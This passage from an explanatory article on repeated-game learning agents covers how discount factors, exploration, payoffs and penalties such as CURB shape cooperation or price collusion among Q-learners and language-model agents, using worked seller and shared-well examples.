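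For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a direct test would be to train otherwise identical models at discount factors (γ) such as 0.3, 0.55 and 0.9, which lie below, between and above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. Naive pairs would probably defect at all three, so the test also needs a method that can reach cooperation. With Advantage Alignment, the experimenter would have to vary γ in the rewards but hold it fixed in the extra term, because lowering it there would also weaken the pressure to reciprocate. If the agents still cooperated at 0.3, the extra term would be sustaining cooperation that the game's rewards don't support. A partner retrained with ordinary GRPO at the same γ should then learn to defect.

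## Choosing settings to support or prevent cooperation

A developer who wants farms' agents to share a well and another who wants sellers' agents to compete can follow the same procedure.

1. Write down the four payoffs as the agents will receive them, including any fees or penalties, and compute g and l.
2. Work out the effective discount factor twice, once for training and once for deployment.
3. Compute the thresholds and the basin size, and look up how often people cooperate in similar games.
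4. Correct that forecast for the kind of agent.
5. Change a setting, retrain many independent pairs, and test what holds up any cooperation that remains.
6. Repeat the tests under the conditions the agents will meet in use.

In the table below, the developer trains the agents, the firm puts them to work, and the market includes customers, rivals and regulators.

| Setting | Effect on cooperation | Shown on | Strength of evidence | Who controls it |
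|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | A higher value usually raises it | Q-learners; prompted language models, with mixed results | Strong for Q-learners, missing for trained language models | Developer, or the firm if agents keep learning |
| Episode ending | A known last round lowers it | People; single learners facing time limits | Strong for people, indirect for pairs of learners | Developer in training, market in use |
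| Relative payoffs (g and l) | Smaller values raise it | People; Q-learners | Strong | Market; the developer can add rewards or penalties |
| Payoff scale | None in people; can matter if starting estimates don't scale too | People; Q-learners by calculation | Moderate for people, weak for learners | Developer |
| Partner pool | Changing partners lowers it; partners that already reciprocate raise it | Q-learners; language models | Moderate, from few studies | Developer in training, market in use |
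| Starting policy | Reciprocity at the start helps; random or unconditional play favors defection | Q-learners; language models | Moderate | Developer |
| Exploration | More of it ends mistaken cooperation, but can help where a forgiving strategy is an equilibrium | Q-learners | Strong that it matters; the direction depends on the game | Developer, then firm |
| Memory | Without it agents can't punish; beyond one round the effect is small or mixed | Q-learners; small language models | Strong for none against one round in pricing, weak beyond that | Developer, then firm |
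| Visible round number | Lets agents learn to defect near a fixed end | People; single learners | Untested in trained pairs | Developer, then firm |

Some settings affect cooperation much more than others. In regressions on Q-learners with one round of memory, Kasberger and colleagues found that raising the discount factor by 0.1 increased cooperation by about 9 percentage points on average. Raising the reward R by one point increased it by 2 percentage points, and raising the learning rate by 0.1 increased it by only about 1. In their full data, adding a second round of memory also increased cooperation by only about 1 percentage point.

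Some effects in the table can reverse. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) placed many learners on a grid and found the usual pattern, with almost no cooperation at discount factors of 0.7 or less. But in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), where rewards included a reputation score, cooperation peaked at an intermediate discount factor. When the discount factor was near 1, distant payoffs outweighed the immediate benefit of a good reputation. The effect of the partner pool is also less predictable for prompted language models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, five small models cooperated somewhat less with a fixed opponent than with changing ones, while people cooperated more with a fixed opponent.

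### Two sellers who should compete

Two sellers each choose a high or low price every day. Each earns 10 points if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. Mutual cooperation earns each seller 4 points more than mutual defection. The gain from undercutting and the loss from being undercut are also 4 points each, so g = l = 1. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 and the risk threshold is 0.67. With these values, the basin size is (1 − d)/d, where d is the effective discount factor.

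Suppose the developer is considering cutting d from 0.9 to either 0.6 or 0.45. The human forecasts below are the median cooperation rates from sessions in similar positions relative to the thresholds. The Q-learner forecasts come from the neighboring games with R = 32 and R = 40, whose values of g and l lie on either side of 1.

| Effective discount factor | Basin size | People | Q-learners that stop exploring | Q-learners that keep exploring |
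|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 55% | 9–39% | 0–3% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 18% | Under 1% | About 0% |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 14% | About 0% | About 0% |

For people, the cut to 0.6 produces most of the drop in cooperation. It makes high prices too risky for a seller that is less than 67 percent sure its rival will also keep prices high. High prices remain an equilibrium, though, and communicating can give sellers the confidence they lack, as it did for groups of people with a similar basin size. If the sellers' agents can communicate, the developer should go below 0.5.

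Judging by the Q-learning results, Q-learners that keep exploring would probably charge low prices at 0.9 even without the shorter horizon. Someone who relied on the human figures would expect high prices more than half the time at 0.9, and would credit the shorter horizon with preventing them.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Janusz Meylahn and Maximilian Schäfer explain why. They expect firms to leave exploration on, because demand changes. Learners that never stop exploring don't settle on one strategy for good, so the useful prediction is where they spend most of their time. For each pair of strategies, Meylahn and Schäfer look for the situation in which a learner's two estimates lie closest together, since chance can most easily reverse the order there. With almost no exploration, this smallest gap is proportional to γ − g when both learners play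 win-stay-lose-shift, and to l when both always defect. Cooperation should therefore be the more durable state if γ − g is larger than l, or

γ > g + l.

With an exploration rate of ε, the requirement rises to

γ > 2(g + l) / [(1 − ε)(2 − ε(2 + g + l))].

For the two sellers g + l is 2, so no discount factor is high enough.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition on 13,680 combinations of settings, with discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85 and exploration rates from 10 to 20 percent. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets at most 0.5. The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether mutual cooperation would.

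The condition is less reliable at longer horizons. In the game with R = 40, g + l is 1.53, so the condition rules out durable cooperation. Yet Kasberger and colleagues' learners mostly cooperated in that game at γ = 0.95, even when they never stopped exploring. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which stopped exploring and had 15 prices to choose from, also colluded heavily at γ = 0.95. A low forecast from a two-price table is therefore only a reason to test the real market.

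### The same numbers at a shared well

The players could instead be two farms that draw on one well. Cooperating now means withdrawing little water rather than charging a high price. The payoffs are still 14, 10, 6 and 2, but here the neighbors want cooperation. If people make the daily decisions, the obvious settings are a long horizon, a fixed partner and a chance to talk. At d = 0.9, people would cooperate in about 55 percent of rounds even without talking.

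For Q-learners that keep exploring, a longer horizon is unlikely to be enough, and the payoffs have to change. Suppose the water district charges c points for every large withdrawal. This lowers T to 14 − c and P to 6 − c, so

g = l = (4 − c)/(4 + c).

| Fee | g and l | Basin size at γ = 0.8 | Lowest γ for durable cooperation at 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | None |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
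| 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A fee of 3 with γ = 0.8 leaves a wide margin and stays within the range that Meylahn and Schäfer tested. Most of that margin comes from the fee, which reduces the gain from taking more water to 1 point. A fee of 4 would remove the dilemma. If the district can't charge a fee, a developer could subtract it from the learners' rewards during training, but learners that then kept training with the real payoffs would gradually stop cooperating.

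Based on the table of settings, a developer who wants cooperation should also keep the same two learners together, give them at least one round of memory, and start them with estimates that favor a reciprocal strategy. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to push language models toward defection, so they need either partners that already reciprocate or a form of opponent shaping.

The district should also count the rounds in which both farms hold back, instead of relying on average cooperation. Near the predicted boundary, one of Meylahn and Schäfer's learners was exploiting the other much of the time, though each did so about equally over a run. If the farms did the same, both could do tolerably well while the water level kept falling.

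### Penalizing retaliation

Shortening the horizon is a blunt way to prevent collusion. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) kept the horizon unchanged and penalized sellers for reacting to price cuts. Their method, CURB, combines this penalty with synthetic experience.

To set the penalty, the program compares the prices a seller charged over the last 500 rounds after its rival priced below the recent median with those it charged after the rival priced higher. The total variation distance between the two sets is 0 if the seller priced the same way in both cases and 1 if the sets don't overlap. For example, if only two prices are possible, a seller that charges the high price 90 percent of the time after its rival charges the high price, and 20 percent of the time after its rival cuts, has a distance of 0.7. The program multiplies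 this distance by a penalty strength, λ, and subtracts the result from the seller's reward. Every 100 rounds it also feeds each seller five invented rounds in which that seller undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates.

Sivachandran and Paleja used the simulated market from Calvano and colleagues' study, with 20 training runs per condition and γ at 0.95. Their collusion index uses the profit gain measure from that study, on a scale from 0 to 1.

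| Treatment | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Platform shows customers a seller chosen by current price | 0.07 |
| Platform also considers past prices | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 0.002 |

A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented rounds alone hardly reduced it. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. The method also worked when firms chose quantities and when neural networks replaced the tables of estimates. In a test that forced one firm to cut its price, an untreated rival followed the cut, while a rival trained with the penalty alone held its price.

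Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a large enough penalty leaves no equilibrium that depends on punishment, but the proof requires a far larger penalty than they tested. For the two sellers above, with grim trigger at a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect detection of price cuts, I calculate from their formula that λ must be at least 36 points. The largest λ in the experiments was half the monopoly profit, which would be 5 points here. The proof covers only two players, and it doesn't rule out high prices that both sellers charge regardless of what the other does. The invented rounds are meant to address that possibility, but there is no guarantee that they work.

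The program calculates the profit in each invented round from a known demand formula, which a firm in a real market may not have. Costs in the simulated market also never changed. If both sellers faced the same cost changes, one seller's price could follow the other's for innocent reasons, and the penalty might still apply. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether their measure would detect collusion that doesn't depend on retaliation.

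### When firms choose the learning settings

A firm that earns more from high prices has little reason to install such a penalty, so it helps to know which settings firms would choose for themselves. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) analyzes two firms that use Q-learners without memory. Each firm chooses its learner's exploration rate once, and the learners then play indefinitely. In every equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn more than the competitive profit.

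The two-seller payoffs show how the proof works. Suppose one firm sets exploration to zero and its rival sets it to 10 percent. Both learners end up preferring the low price, but the rival still charges the high price in 5 percent of rounds because it explores. The firm that never explores earns 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 14 = 6.4 points a round, and its rival earns 5.8. A firm can therefore earn more than the competitive 6 points by turning exploration off, whatever positive rate its rival has chosen. If neither explores, some starting estimates lock both into the high price, and their expected profit is again above 6. Each firm must therefore earn more than 6 in equilibrium, since otherwise it would do better by turning exploration off.

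Conjeaud's simulations also have equilibria in which both firms explore more than would maximize their joint profit. The firm that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it exploits the other's high price until the other learns this too. This rivalry weakens collusion but does not end it. Adding more firms brings profits closer to the competitive level.

The two sellers' payoffs match the shared-pool game with a growth factor G of 4/3, and Conjeaud detected no coupled cooperation when G was below 1.4. For these sellers, then, the main danger is switching exploration off. Shortening the horizon wouldn't help, because Conjeaud's results also hold with a discount factor of 0.

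Firms can also adjust how a learner uses its estimates. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023), each firm can add a fixed bonus to the learner's estimate for the cooperative action before the learner compares the two actions. If a learner values the low price at 6.2 points a round and the high price at 5.9, a bonus of 0.5 for the high price makes it charge that price. The bonus can cost the firm money while its rival undercuts it, but it makes long spells of low prices rarer and shorter. An unbiased rival can exploit a firm whose bonus is too large, which limits the bonus each firm will choose.

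Compte finds that the biases firms would choose in equilibrium can strongly foster collusion, even when separate random shocks to each firm's profits make it hard for ordinary learners to return to high prices together. A firm could discover a profitable bias through routine A/B testing, without intending to collude, and outsiders might find the bias hard to detect.

In Wang and Wu's theory, a firm can also shift the long-run outcome toward equilibria that earn it more by using a learner that explores more at a given profit. Also in the theory, longer memory never reduces the lowest value that learning selects, measured on the scale that determines how readily each player explores.

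All three analyses leave out something that would matter to a real firm. For example, Conjeaud's firms care only about long-run averages, so losses during learning don't matter to them, and Compte assumes that firms find their best bias but doesn't model how they search for it. I still think the results give regulators good reason to ask for the exploration schedule and the action-selection rule along with the discount factor.

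### Planning costs and deployment

A short horizon affects every decision the agent makes. Suppose a seller can spend 10 points today on storage that adds 2 points to its profit in every later round. With discount factor d, those additions are worth 2d/(1 − d), which is 18 points at d = 0.9 and 3 points at d = 0.6. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.6 to discourage collusion therefore also makes the seller turn down a profitable investment. A firm could limit the damage by giving the short horizon only to the agent that sets prices and leaving investment to another. That separation would be awkward where stock and prices depend closely on each other, and a penalty on retaliation may do less damage there.

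Deployment can also restore a horizon that training removed. How easily this happens depends on whether the developer shortened the horizon through γ or through the length of training episodes. Suppose one developer trains a pair of sellers with γ = 0.6 in an endless market, and another trains a pair with γ = 1 but ends each supergame with probability 0.4. Both effective discount factors are 0.6. If the agents then keep learning in a market that never closes, the first pair's factor stays at 0.6, because γ is part of the learning rule, while the second pair's rises to 1. A developer who expects learning to continue should therefore shorten the horizon by lowering γ rather than by shortening training episodes, and should check that the firm can't easily change γ.

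Freezing the agents avoids this problem for Q-learners. It works less well for language models, because a firm can write a long horizon into the prompt without changing the weights. Selecting agents by their profits can also lengthen the horizon again.

There is little direct evidence on such mismatches. Kasberger and colleagues measured cooperation as a continuation of training, with the same partner and incentives. Sivachandran and Paleja came closer with the platform treatments in the table above, although they changed the market's rules rather than the horizon. They trained sellers under each platform rule and then tested them without it. Prices stayed well below the untreated level, so learned behavior can outlast the conditions that produced it.

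The mismatch can also hurt cooperation. A farm's agent trained for a permanent relationship may keep making small withdrawals even when a neighbor is about to sell their farm and has no reason to limit their own.

### How the procedure goes wrong

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The developer counts the horizon twice, with random endings and a discount factor that both stand for the same delay | Cooperation is lower than forecast, and rises when γ is set to 1 |
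| The value of the next supergame leaks into the last round | Changing the continuation probability hardly changes behavior |
| The reward in the code differs from the payoff table | Recomputing g and l from logged rewards gives different thresholds |
| Cooperation rests on poor estimates | It fades when exploration rises, or when one agent retrains against a frozen partner |
| An average hides a cycle | Cooperation is near 50 percent and both agents switch moves every round |
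| Too few training runs | Some pairs cooperate almost always and others almost never |
| Firms use unequal exploration rates | One seller earns more than the competitive profit and the other earns less |
| Selection favors long-run profit | Prices rise from one generation of agents to the next under unchanged settings |
| The prompt restores the horizon | The same weights set higher prices when the instructions mention future profit |
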